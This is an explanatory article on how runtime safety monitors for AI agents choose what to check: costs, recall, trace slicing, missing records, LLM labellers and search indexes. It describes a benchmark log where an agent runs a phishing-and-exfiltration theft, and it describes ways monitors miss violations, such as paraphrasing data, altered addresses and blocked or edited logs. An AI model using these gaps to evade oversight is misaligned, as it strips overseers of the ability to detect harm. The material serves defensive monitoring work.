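# How safety monitors check only the relevant parts of large AI systems, and what they miss

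## What a runtime monitor reads and what it costs to read everything

A runtime monitor is a program that examines what an AI system does, either while the system runs or from its records soon afterwards, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use monitors to catch users who want help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and to catch models taking harmful actions that no user requested. A busy system produces far too much material to examine all of it carefully. In practice, a monitor examines a small part closely and skims or skips the rest, so its usefulness depends on how it picks that part.

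Engineers monitored ordinary software this way long before language models existed. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) presents monitoring as a compromise. Proving in advance that a program can never go wrong means working through every state it could reach, and there are soon too many to check, whereas a monitor checks only the run that is happening. The survey gives the example of a payment system in which no user may make a transaction before logging in. A monitor for this rule receives events one by one, keeps track of who has logged in, and reports any transaction by a user who has not. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same argument to language models. Proof in advance takes too much computation for models of that size, and people use them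 in situations that the training data did not cover.

Unlike the login rule, the question of whether something is harmful has no yes-or-no answer. A monitor for a language model usually works from a policy written in ordinary prose and returns a score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe such a monitor by three choices: which part of the record it reads, when it checks, and how it converts what it reads into a score (theirs runs from 1 to 10). The monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

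### During the run or afterwards

A runtime monitor reads a log, or trace, which lists messages, reasoning text, tool calls and their results in time order. A tool call is a model's instruction to an outside program, such as one to search the web or send an email. An agent is a model that works by making tool calls in a loop.

One of the synthetic logs that Pramod and colleagues built shows why it matters when a monitor checks. Over 72 messages, numbered from 0, a user leads an agent through a theft in small steps, with harmless requests mixed in. At message 14, the agent drafts an email to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. It commits to sending the email at message 25 and sends it at message 32. By message 51, the agent has logged in as an employee, and at message 68 it emails the company's financial data to the attacker. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit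 only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68. Before message 25, the agent has done nothing harmful. A flag at message 71 would be correct but too late, because nobody can get the data back.

A monitor that works during generation can stop the theft halfway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a classifier that first assesses the user's prompt and then reads the model's answer in small batches as it appears, always together with the prompt. This adds work while a customer waits. Searching stored logs barely burdens the running system and allows repeated passes through the complete record, but as Cassar and colleagues point out, it detects a violation only after the fact. A third kind of monitor runs alongside the system without holding it up, and may lag behind. How much lag is tolerable depends on the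 attack. In the benchmark's step-by-step thefts, the window for a useful flag has a median length of ten messages. For prompt injection, where a web page or email that the agent reads contains hidden instructions, the median is two, so a monitor that trails by three messages would usually be no better at preventing the harm than a later log search.

### Logs and activations

A log is text, and anyone can read it. The other material a monitor can examine lies inside the model and takes more explaining.

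A language model breaks text into tokens, short pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "Get your free prize", an example of spam in *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026), becomes about four tokens, one per word. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers and updates it in a series of processing stages called layers. These lists are the model's activations. Google's open model Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and lists of 3,584 numbers (*Gemma 2*, 2024), so it computes 42 successive lists for "prize", and the later ones can reflect the preceding word, "free".

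A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest spam probe would multiply each of the 3,584 numbers for "prize" at one layer by a weight learned from examples of spam and ordinary mail, add up the results and flag the message if the total passes a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations in its normal operation, and the probe adds only its own small calculation.

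The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person, though, and a probe's 3,584 weights don't either. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that tries to rewrite each list in more readable terms. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, it approximates a list **x** as a weighted sum of learned directions,

**x** ≈ f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + f_M**d_M**,

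A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates **x** as a weighted sum of M directions plus a constant term, where M is much larger than the length of **x** but nearly all the weights f are zero for any given token. Each direction **d** is an SAE feature, which "fires" on a token when its weight is above zero. In the spam example, one feature fires on words that make an offer ("free", "prize") and another on words that address a person ("your"). Spanioli and David's classifier flags the message because it contains an offer and does not end on a personal address, while "Thanks, John" passes because it ends on a name. Real features are messier, and some have no meaning that anyone can describe.

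### The bill for reading everything

Logs are cheap to store but expensive to analyze with a language model. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second language model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service if the monitor is about as capable as the model it watches, because it has to process the same text with a network of similar size. A smaller monitor costs less, and Cunningham and colleagues put the computing overhead of an earlier Anthropic system at 23%. Their first replacement for that system, which read questions and answers together, was harder to fool but raised the cost of the safeguard by 50%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) concentrates its comparison of language-model monitors on models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, because more expensive ones would be hard to deploy.

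The doubling estimate assumes that the monitor reads everything once. But an agent's log keeps growing, and a monitor that needs context may reread it from the top at every check. If the 72 messages of the password theft were equally long and the monitor checked after each one, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 messages' worth of text instead of 72, or about 36 times as much. For the monitors they run on their own machines, Pramod and colleagues also average five separate scores at each check, which multiplies the computation again. Letting the monitor reason in writing before it scores makes its output ten to a hundred times longer. They add that the gap between rereading and reading once is smaller in practice, since most monitors check only at some messages. Reusing the computation from earlier parts of the text also helps. Still, the amount of rereading grows with the square of the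 log's length, and agents' logs are getting longer.

With activations the difficulty moves to storage. For Gemma-2-9B, keeping one list per layer at two bytes per number, the precision at which Spanioli and David ran the model, the sum is

42 layers × 3,584 numbers × 2 bytes = 301,056 bytes,

or about 301 kilobytes for every token. A million tokens, something like eight novels, would take about 301 gigabytes. The same million tokens as text, at a generous four bytes each, fit into four megabytes, so the activations are some 75,000 times bulkier. *Llama Scope* (2024) contains a similar comparison for a single list per token in another open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and even there the ratio is 4,096 to one.

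Lieberum and colleagues stored activations on this scale to train their sparse autoencoders. They saved about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes), reading three places in every layer and using four bytes per number. Eight billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took about 100 tebibytes. They judged this worthwhile because keeping the activations for somewhere between 10 and 100 days cost at least ten times less than running the model over the text again. A company that discards its activations can recover them from the stored text only by rerunning the model, so for most traffic a monitor reads activations as the model produces them or does not read them at all.

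Translating all the activations into SAE features during the run doesn't solve the problem, because it takes a lot of computation. Spanioli and David count about 59 million multiplications per token for an SAE with about 16,000 features at a single layer. Across 42 layers that makes about 2.5 billion, compared with roughly nine billion for the model itself (by the usual rule of thumb of one per parameter). Lieberum and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 131,000 features for every layer of this model, and computing all of those features would take more than twice as much work as running the model.

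### Choosing what to check

Monitors therefore select which parts of a system to examine closely. A slice is the part of a log, or of a model's internal state, that goes to one check. The full check is the most careful examination available, such as a strong language model or a human expert reading the whole slice. A relevance test is the rule or model used to choose which slices get the full check and which ones the monitor skips. Examples include a keyword, a probe, or a small language model with a short prompt.

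Three numbers describe how well such a test works. Recall is the share of important events that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate is how common the important events are, and it affects a monitor's results more than newcomers tend to expect. Suppose that a system produces a million slices a day and that 100 of them matter, a base rate of one in 10,000. A relevance test with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate selects 90 of the 100 important slices together with 9,999 harmless ones. This reduces the work of the full check by about 99%, but fewer than one in a hundred of the selected slices matter. On a test set in which half the slices were harmful, about 99% of the slices flagged by the same test would be harmful.

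This is why Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false positive rate rather than scores that depend on the mix of harmful and harmless logs. But they allow a rate of 10%, which would send about 100,000 harmless slices a day to the full check on the imaginary traffic above. A good result at that rate is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor would perform in a deployment that can review fewer slices. It also matters to measure false alarms and misses separately, because a monitor can keep false alarms low simply by rarely flagging anything. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the very small model Qwen3-0.6B raised relatively few false alarms but was among the worse models on misses.

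Some relevance tests are exact, meaning that they provably skip nothing that could change the monitor's verdict. For example, when the monitor checks the login rule for one user, Ana, records about other users cannot affect the verdict, so a test that selects all of Ana's records and no others is exact. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) includes a correctness proof for a general method of dividing logs in this way. An exact test may still select many slices that turn out to be harmless. Approximate tests, such as a probe's score or a small model's output, have no such guarantee and can miss events that matter.

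The guarantee is also only as good as the rule. If a thief logs in with Ana's password and then empties her account, the login rule still holds, so an exact test for that rule won't detect the theft. For the things people most want to catch in language models, nobody has a rule that a test could check exactly. Pramod and colleagues accept that the full set of harmful intentions cannot be known in advance and that any written safety specification will be incomplete. A relevance test for "harmful" is therefore approximate, however well it performs on known examples.

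### Why the two errors are unequal

If the test selects a harmless slice by mistake, the system spends some money on a full check that finds nothing. But when the test wrongly skips an important slice, no later step examines it, even though the full check might have detected the event at once.

Designers of search software faced the same problem. A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set, used to check whether the set contains an item. It can give a wrong "yes" but never a wrong "no". *Similarity Problems in High Dimensions* (2019) describes placing such a filter in front of a slower, exact lookup. The lookup corrects every wrong "yes", so the pair is as reliable as the lookup alone. A filter that could also give a wrong "no" would make the pair less reliable, however good the lookup was. Similarly, a monitor whose relevance test has 90% recall cannot catch more than 90% of important events,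 even if its full check is perfect.

A relevance test should therefore lean towards selecting too much. Cunningham and colleagues apply this in their cascade, where a check that uses little compute decides which conversations go to a check that uses more. The first check can wrongly flag harmless conversations fairly often, because a flag sends a conversation to the second check instead of blocking it. If the flag itself cut off the user, each false positive would turn away a customer, and the case for selecting too much would be weaker.

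The monitor can't flag slices too freely, because the full check has to keep up. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which human reviewers could examine only 2% of an AI system's runs. When the queue outgrows the reviewers, somebody has to drop slices from it. A harmless slice near the front can then crowd out an important one further back, so that a false alarm leads to a missed problem.

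A skipped slice is sometimes checked later. A flag later in the same conversation may prompt a reviewer to read back to the beginning, a victim may complain, or the company may search the log again with a better test if it has kept it. Each of these depends on something outside the original decision to skip. The monitor's own figures don't show that a second look is needed, because anyone can count the harmless slices in the review queue, but the ten important slices that the test missed are among some 990,000 others that nobody opened.

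## Splitting a log by the objects a rule mentions

When a rule is precise enough, a monitor can skip most of a log without missing any violation. Parametric trace slicing, which engineers developed for ordinary programs, does this by splitting the log into a short log for each object the rule concerns, such as each file or user, and checking each short log on its own. Selecting Ana's records to check the login rule for her was a simple case of this method.

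### Events, bindings and slices

In this method, an event has a name and a list of the objects involved. In send⟨payroll⟩, the name is "send" and the object is a file called payroll. The rule has a parameter, "file", and the event gives it the value "payroll". An assignment of values to parameters is called a binding. An event can bind several parameters, such as a file and a recipient in send⟨payroll, Bob⟩, or none, such as when it only records that the session has started.

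Grigore Roşu and Feng Chen define the slice of a log τ for a binding θ in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, adding one event at a time:

ε↾θ = ε

(τ e⟨θ′⟩)↾θ = (τ↾θ) e, if θ′ ⊑ θ

(τ e⟨θ′⟩)↾θ = τ↾θ, otherwise.

Here ε is the empty log, and θ′ ⊑ θ means that θ contains every assignment in θ′. An event is in the slice for θ if θ contains the event's binding, and the slice keeps only the event's name. An event with no binding is in every slice. An event that binds anything outside θ is left out, so send⟨payroll, Bob⟩ is not in the slice for payroll alone. It is in the slice for payroll and Bob together, which also includes approve⟨payroll⟩.

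### A log with two files

Suppose an agent handles two confidential files, payroll and roadmap. A person must approve a file before the agent sends it, and each approval lets the agent send that file once. A small automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed moves between them, can check this rule for one file. It starts in the state "locked". An approval moves it to "cleared", and sending the file moves it back to "locked". Sending the file while the automaton is locked moves it to "violation", where it stays. Reading the file doesn't change the state.

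| Record | Event | State for payroll | State for roadmap | State without file names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read⟨payroll⟩ | locked | locked | locked |
| 2 | read⟨roadmap⟩ | locked | locked | locked |
| 3 | approve⟨payroll⟩ | cleared | locked | cleared |
| 4 | approve⟨roadmap⟩ | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| 5 | send⟨payroll⟩ | locked | cleared | locked |
| 6 | send⟨roadmap⟩ | locked | locked | **violation** |
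| 7 | send⟨payroll⟩ | **violation** | locked | violation |

The slice for payroll is *read, approve, send, send*, and the slice for roadmap is *read, approve, send*. Only the payroll slice breaks the rule, at record 7, where the agent sends payroll a second time on the same approval.

In the last column, the monitor drops the file names and runs a single automaton on the whole log. Two approvals in a row leave this automaton in the cleared state, just as one would, and the first sending uses up both. Record 6 then causes a false alarm about a file that a person did approve. The real violation at record 7 goes unnoticed because the automaton is already in its violation state. A monitor that drops the names can also miss a violation without raising any alarm. If a person approves roadmap and the agent sends payroll, the remaining log is *approve, send*, which appears to follow the rule.

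*A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ordinary programming. Checking a file's permissions and then opening it is unsafe, because an attacker can swap the file between the two steps. A monitor that ignores file names would wrongly report this mistake in a program that checks one file and opens another.

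### One table instead of many passes

Applying the definition directly would require reading the log once for every file. The online algorithms in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* read it only once, while the system runs. They keep a table that maps each binding to the current state of its copy of the automaton, so the monitor doesn't need to store the slices.

When send⟨payroll⟩ arrives, the monitor looks up payroll's copy, moves it to its next state and stores that state. If payroll is not in the table yet, the monitor creates a copy that takes its initial state from the largest binding in the table that the new binding contains. For the first event about a file, that is the empty binding, whose state reflects any earlier events that involved no particular file.

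If a log has 10,000 events about 500 files, and each event concerns one file, a monitor without the table reads the log 500 times and inspects five million events in total, counting repeats. The table reduces this work to 10,000 lookups and 10,000 updates.

The saving is smaller when a rule has several parameters. If the rule concerned pairs of a file and a recipient, approve⟨payroll⟩ would have to update a copy for every recipient already paired with payroll. The simplest online algorithm finds these copies by searching all the bindings it has seen. A faster one keeps a second table that lists, for each binding, the larger bindings that contain it.

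Shen and colleagues describe two further ways to avoid creating copies that can never lead to an alarm. One algorithm creates a copy only when an event could start a violation. In the file example, it would ignore readings and create a copy only when a file is first approved or sent. The other analyses the rule in advance to find which parameters earlier events must have bound for a given event to contribute to a verdict.

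The monitor also has to remove entries, or the table grows for as long as the system runs. Languages such as Java and Python free an object's memory once the program can no longer reach it. No later event can involve that object, so the monitor can delete its entry. Reger (2017) explains in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* that the monitor can sometimes also decide at this point whether the program broke a rule. If a program must close every file it opens, a file that is still open when the program can no longer reach it breaks the rule. Reger proposes finding such moments by analysing the program's code beforehand, but he had not yet built this.

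A file name in an agent's log doesn't become unreachable in this way, since the agent might use the payroll file again next month. But with the approval rule, the monitor can delete any copy in the locked state, because a new copy would start in the same state. It needs to keep only the copies for files that have an unused approval or are already in violation. If it deleted a cleared copy to save memory, it would raise a false alarm when the agent sent the approved file.

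### What happened on 1,463 Python projects

Shen and colleagues implemented these algorithms in PyMOP, a monitoring tool for Python. They wrote 73 rules about the correct use of Python and its popular libraries, for instance that a program must sort a list before running a binary search on it. They monitored 290,133 unit tests, the short programs developers use to check their own code, in 1,463 projects on GitHub. The tests produced about 18 million events, and PyMOP created about 5.7 million copies of its automata, roughly one for every three events.

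The table below gives the running time with monitoring divided by the running time without it.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest online version | 9.08 | 33.96 | 5,500.27 |
| With a second table of larger bindings | 6.61 | 17.15 | 879.01 |
| With advance analysis of the rule | 5.78 | 12.33 | 848.76 |

The version with advance analysis was the only one to finish on all 1,463 projects, and it was the fastest on 69.3% of the 1,437 projects that every version could handle. The choice made little difference on most projects, since all the versions finished within about two seconds of each other on 849 of them.

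These tests have a median running time of 1.1 seconds, so even a small amount of extra work can make them six to twelve times slower. That slowdown would be hard to accept in a service with customers waiting, but the added time averages only three to ten milliseconds per event. A language model usually takes seconds to produce a tool call, so similar bookkeeping would barely slow an agent down.

Exact monitoring can still raise false alarms. Shen and colleagues inspected 240 distinct violations by hand, which can take up to an hour per violation. They classified 121 (50.4%) as real bugs and 103 (42.9%) as false alarms, and could not classify the other 16. Some false alarms came from rules that were too strict or did not fit what the developers were doing. For example, one rule requires a program to fix the starting value of its random number generator so that others can repeat its results,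 but some programs do not need repeatable results. Other false alarms occurred because PyMOP missed relevant events, such as file accesses by an outside library.

The number of violations PyMOP found also depended heavily on which functions it monitored. Before a program runs, the tool inserts code that reports events to the monitor. With the same rules, it found 742 violations when it inserted this code only into functions written in Python, and 5,813 when it also covered functions written in C.

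Slicing is therefore exact only if someone has written the rule down and the log is complete and identifies objects consistently. If payroll appears under two names, the monitor will put its approval in one slice and its sending in another. The verdict applies only to the written rule.

### When records are missing

Suppose that record 3 in the example, the approval of payroll, never reaches the monitor. If the monitor doesn't detect the gap, it raises a false alarm at record 5, because the agent appears to have read payroll and then sent it without approval. If the record of a sending is missing instead, the monitor may miss a violation.

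Numbering the records makes such a gap visible. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) shows what a monitor can still conclude when there is one. The monitor tracks every state the automaton could be in and reports a violation only when every possible state is a violation, so it raises no false alarms but misses some violations.

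The copy for payroll is locked before the gap. The missing record could be a reading, an approval or a sending of payroll, or it could concern another file, so after the gap the copy could be in any of its three states. The sending at record 5 leaves it locked if the missing record was an approval, and in violation otherwise. Both are possible, so the monitor raises no alarm. The second sending, at record 7, leads to violation from either state. One missing record can contain at most one approval, and the agent has sent the file twice, so a violation is certain and the monitor raises an alarm.

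All three records for roadmap arrived, and none breaks the rule. But the monitor still can't report roadmap as clean, because the missing record might show that the file was sent earlier without approval. One missing record with no file name therefore puts every clean verdict in doubt.

Which records are missing can matter more than how many. Kushwaha and colleagues use the rule that a program may not change a collection of items while stepping through it. In their example of eight events, the program breaks this rule twice. The monitor can still prove a violation when one set of four events is missing, but when a different four are missing, including both changes to the collection, it cannot determine whether the program broke the rule.

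Some systems leave gaps in the log on purpose. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) discusses monitors that switch off to stay within a time budget, and methods for estimating the probability of a violation from the incomplete log. Such an estimate can help people decide which logs to inspect first, but does not restore the guarantee. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) presents a method that carries gaps and imprecise values through every step of a calculation, so that the verdicts it can still give are correct.

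An attacker may also remove records selectively. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that depend on events from several machines. For example, a rule might limit the total number of files that two agents on different machines may send. If the second agent's files push the total over the limit and an attacker blocks the report, the monitor has the same records as if the second agent had sent nothing. A monitor that must answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline will be wrong in one of these cases. Kekatos and colleagues prove that a monitor with a deadline can avoid such errors only if it may also answer "unknown".

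For this sending limit, a violation found in the records remains a violation even if other records are missing, because further records can't reduce the number of files sent. The monitor can report "no violation" only with proof that the records are complete. Numbering the records isn't enough, because losing the last one leaves no gap in the sequence. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have each machine regularly report the number of its latest event, which adds one small message per machine per time window, however many events there are. If this message fails to arrive, the monitor treats the machine as unavailable and stops reporting "no violation" where that verdict depends on the machine.

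The approval rule is harder to check because a violation is a sending with no earlier approval. The monitor needs proof of completeness even to raise an alarm, unless it can rule out every possible approval, as it could with payroll's second sending.

Kekatos and colleagues tested their system on a swarm of robots whose plans came from a language model. When they injected faults, a simpler monitor wrongly reported no problem three times, and theirs never did. Their proofs assume that the machines report their own events honestly and that an attacker can only block or delay the reports. Catching a machine that leaves events out of its own record requires an independent witness. This is a reason to have the software around an AI agent write the log, so that the agent can't edit it.

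### Rules about free text

An email tool usually has a field for attachments, and ordinary code can turn that field into an event such as send⟨payroll⟩. Other events are harder to extract. If a manager replies "looks fine, go ahead", something has to work out that the reply is an approval and which file it approves.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, split this work between a labelling function and a separate program. At each step, the labelling function uses the text to label which propositions are true. Propositions are true-or-false statements from a fixed list, such as "someone has just approved payroll" or "the agent has just sent payroll". In the tests with free text, the labelling function was a language model. The program then checks the order of the propositions against a rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen always,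 eventually or until something else happens.

The program checks the rule by rewriting it after each step, a technique called progression. For a version of the approval rule in which one approval is enough for good, the formula is

¬send U approve,

or "no sending until an approval". At each step, the program replaces it with

(approve now) ∨ ((no sending now) ∧ (¬send U approve)),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". It then fills in the labels for that step:

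- If there is neither an approval nor a sending, this becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬send U approve)), which is the original rule again, so the program carries it over to the next step.
- If there is an approval, the whole expression is true, and the program reports that the agent has satisfied the rule.
- If there is a sending without an approval, this becomes false ∨ (false ∧ (¬send U approve)), which is false, and the program reports a violation.

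The program never has to reread the log to check the order of events, because the rewritten rule contains everything from earlier steps that still matters. For some unusual formulas, the program can return "not decided yet" when the outcome is already certain, but Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument from earlier work that this seldom happens with practical rules.

They compared this method with language-model judges, which read a whole log and look for violations directly. The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and ran simple science experiments in simulated environments. The method had the best scores in all three, and small models used as labellers did better than much larger models used as judges. Giving the judges a list of correct propositions for each step did not reliably help them, so a large part of their difficulty was keeping track of the order of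 events. In a separate test, smaller models began to make mistakes when two related events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps for a simple rule, but also got worse with a more complex one.

The comparison favours the combined method in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues established the correct answers by running the same checking program with perfect labels. Only labelling errors could therefore lower their method's score. The test could not show whether the formulas captured what people cared about, and formulas that failed to do so caused many of PyMOP's false alarms.

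Alamdari and colleagues prove that this method's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct, but their proof also assumes that the labelling function never assigns a wrong proposition and never omits a relevant one. The six language models they tested as labellers, all from 2025 or earlier, were right 98% to 99% of the time in the science environment, 87% to 99% in the cooking environment, and 77% to 79% with the package deliveries.

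Even at 98% accuracy, a labeller is likely to make errors on a long log. If errors were independent, a log that needed 100 labels would be error-free only about 13% of the time. Many errors would be harmless, but some would change the verdict. If the labeller overlooks a real approval, the next sending causes a false alarm, and if it overlooks an unapproved sending, the monitor misses a violation. Reporting an approval that never happened is worse under this rule, because the program then treats the rule as permanently satisfied and allows every later sending. Alamdari and colleagues also built a version that restarts the rule after each verdict, which limits how long the effect of one such mistake can last.

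Labelling also brings back much of the reading that slicing avoids, because a model has to read each step before the program can check it. Using a small model reduces the computation, but the monitor can then catch only what that model recognises. Where the log consists of structured tool calls, ordinary code can label them with little computation and far fewer errors. But if the agent copies the salary figures into the body of an email instead of attaching the file, the log contains no send⟨payroll⟩ event, and the monitor finds no violation in payroll's slice.

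## Tree and spatial indexes that let a monitor skip regions

An investigator looking for salary figures that an agent pasted into an email may have to search the whole log for very large messages, a particular recipient, or text that resembles the salary list. An index is a data structure that lets such a search skip groups of records without opening them. It stores a short description of each group, and the search skips any group whose description rules out a match. *Curse of Dimensionality in the Application of Pivot-based Indexes* (2009) presents this as a loop that checks whether the index excludes each region and scans the region's members only if it doesn't.

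### Blocks of a stored log

Suppose a company stores a million tool calls in 1,000 blocks of 1,000, in order of arrival. For each block, it keeps the smallest and largest values of a few fields, such as the time and the message size. To find messages over 50 megabytes, the search reads the 1,000 maximum message sizes and opens only the blocks whose maximum is above 50. A block whose largest message is 12 megabytes can't contain a match, so the search can skip it without missing anything.

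How many blocks a search can skip depends on where the matches are. A search for calls between 14:00 and 14:05 opens a few neighbouring blocks, because the blocks are in time order. Large messages could be in any block. If one call in 1,000 exceeded the limit, at random times, about 63% of the blocks would contain at least one, and the search would have to open all of those. At one call in 100,000, it would open only about 1%. This kind of index therefore works well for rare events, provided that one of the stored fields identifies them.

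A minimum and a maximum are of little use for values such as email addresses, which have no meaningful order. Each block can instead have a Bloom filter, the compact summary that can give a wrong "yes" but never a wrong "no". The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, the software applies several hash functions, each a fixed formula that turns the address into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an address, it computes the same positions and checks their bits. If any bit is 0, the address is not in the block, because adding it would have set them all to 1. If they are all 1, the address may be in the block, or other addresses may have set those bits.

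With 10 bits per address and 7 hash functions, the filter for a block with 1,000 different addresses takes up 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. Adding the addresses sets a bit 7,000 times, often one that is already 1, and leaves any given bit at 0 with a probability of about e^(−0.7), or 0.497. An absent address gets a wrong "yes" only if all seven of its bits are 1, which happens with a probability of about

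(1 − e^(−0.7))⁷ ≈ 0.503⁷ ≈ 0.008.

Suppose three of the 1,000 blocks contain a known attacker's address. An investigator searching for that address would open those three blocks and about eight others. But the filter recognises only exact matches, so if the attacker changes one letter of the address, the search will almost always skip the blocks the investigator needed.

### Balls of similar records

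A monitor can search for similar records by treating each record as a point in space. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. Activations are already vectors. The monitor then searches for all stored points within a distance t of a query point q, such as the embedding of a known phishing email.

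The index groups neighbouring points into balls. If a ball has centre c and radius r, every member p satisfies d(p,c) ≤ r, where d is the distance. By the triangle inequality, the direct route from q to c is never longer than the route through p:

d(q,c) ≤ d(q,p) + d(p,c) ≤ d(q,p) + r.

Every member is therefore at least d(q,c) − r from the query. When d(q,c) is greater than r + t, every member is farther than t from the query, and the search can skip the ball after computing one distance.

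For example, suppose the search distance t is 5 and the query is 10 from the ball's centre. If the ball's radius is 3, no member can be closer than 7, so the search skips the ball. If the radius is 6, a member could be as close as 4, so the search has to look inside the ball, even if it finds nothing.

In a ball tree, each ball's members are split between two smaller balls. *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (Ram and Gray, 2012) builds the tree by picking two points that are far apart, assigning every other point to the closer one, and repeating this within each half until no group has more than 20 points. Skipping a ball near the top of the tree also skips everything below it. Unlike a ball tree, a tree of written summaries can't guarantee that a skipped branch contains nothing relevant, because a summary can leave things out.

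### Many detectors and one activation

A monitor might also have thousands of detectors to apply to each activation as the model produces it. Suppose they are all linear probes like the spam probe described earlier, each with its own list of weights **w**. A probe's score on the activation **h** is **w**·**h**. Few probes will raise an alarm on any given token, so it would help to rule out many at once.

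Ram and Gray studied the same calculation for recommendations, where the score predicts how much a user will like a film. They proved an upper limit on the scores of a whole group. Let **m** be the group's centre and R the largest distance from **m** to any detector in it. Splitting **w** into **m** and the remainder **w** − **m** gives

**w**·**h** = **m**·**h** + (**w** − **m**)·**h** ≤ **m**·**h** + R|**h**|,

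where |**h**| is the length of **h**. The last step holds because the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and **w** − **m** has a length of at most R.

Suppose that **m**·**h** = 1, |**h**| = 10 and the alarm threshold is 4. With R = 0.2, no detector in the group can score above 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so the monitor can skip the whole group after one dot product with **m**. With R = 0.9, the limit is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is above the threshold, so the monitor has to compute the individual scores.

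### Why exact skipping tends to fail in high dimensions

The limit allows for the worst case, a detector that differs from the centre in exactly the direction of **h**. This hardly ever happens by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 numbers, so a random difference of length 0.9 would typically change the score by about 0.9 × 10 / √3,584, or 0.15. Nearly all the detectors in the second group would then score between 0.5 and 1.5. None would come near the threshold of 4, but confirming this would require computing the scores.

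Tight groups are also hard to form. Unrelated directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so a large group of unrelated detectors of length 1 has a radius close to 1. In a group of radius 0.2, any two detectors are at most 0.4 apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.92 and they are close to duplicates. A monitor with many such groups could probably save as much computation by deleting some of its detectors.

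Searches by distance have a related problem, because in high dimensions the points tend to be about equally far from the query. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (Loh and Lee, 2026) found that, in one collection of image descriptors, the 100 closest points were all within 1.1 times the distance of the closest for 92% of queries. If the closest point is 10 away from the query, a search can skip a ball of radius 8 only when the ball's centre is more than 18 away, and there may be no such ball.

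*Analytic Performance Model of a Main-Memory Index Structure* (2016) gives the common estimate that tree indexes become slower than a full scan of the data at around 10 to 16 dimensions. *Curse of Dimensionality in Pivot-based Indexes* (2009) shows mathematically that indexes that store each point's distance to a few reference points also cannot significantly outperform a full scan in high dimensions.

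But the number of dimensions alone does not determine how much a tree speeds up a search. The table shows how much faster Ram and Gray's ball tree was than a full scan at finding the highest-scoring item in five of their data sets.

| Data | Dimensions | Speed-up over a full scan |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy (LCDM) | 3 | 29,526 |
| Netflix films | 51 | 1.98 |
| Covertype | 55 | 927.51 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 786 | 2.61 |
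| Blog posts (LiveJournal) | 25,327 | 28.04 |

Netflix and Covertype have almost the same number of dimensions, yet the tree helped hundreds of times more with Covertype. Data that vary in only a few directions, or whose vectors differ greatly in length, are easier to rule out in groups. We would need to measure a language model's activations and a monitor's detectors to know whether they have either property. A monitor does have one advantage over a film recommender, because its threshold can be far above ordinary scores, while the best film may score only slightly higher than the next hundred.

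### Giving up the proof

Most systems that search large collections of embeddings use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which searches only the regions most likely to contain close matches. One common design sorts the vectors into lists around cluster centres. With a million vectors in 1,000 lists, the search could compare the query with the 1,000 centres and then read only the ten closest lists, for about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. This doesn't guarantee that the other 990 lists contain no closer matches.

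Another design links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph. The search starts somewhere in the graph, keeps moving to the linked vector closest to the query, and stops when it finds no closer ones. HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) adds sparser layers on top so that the search can cross the collection in a few long jumps. *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) reports that this search usually arrives near the query but often finds only some of the nearest neighbours, because the graph lacks useful links between them. A third method, locality-sensitive hashing, uses hash functions that tend to put similar vectors in the same bucket. *TENNOR* (2026) explains that this gives a short list of candidates without a full scan. The SLIDE software uses this method to skip parts of a neural network during training, not for monitoring.

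Developers of these indexes also report recall, which *OOD-DiskANN* (2022) defines as the overlap between the k results of a search and the true k nearest neighbours, averaged over a representative set of queries. This is different from the share of important events that a monitor catches. An average recall of 0.99 could mean that every query returns 99 of its 100 nearest neighbours, or that 99% of queries return all of them and 1% return none.

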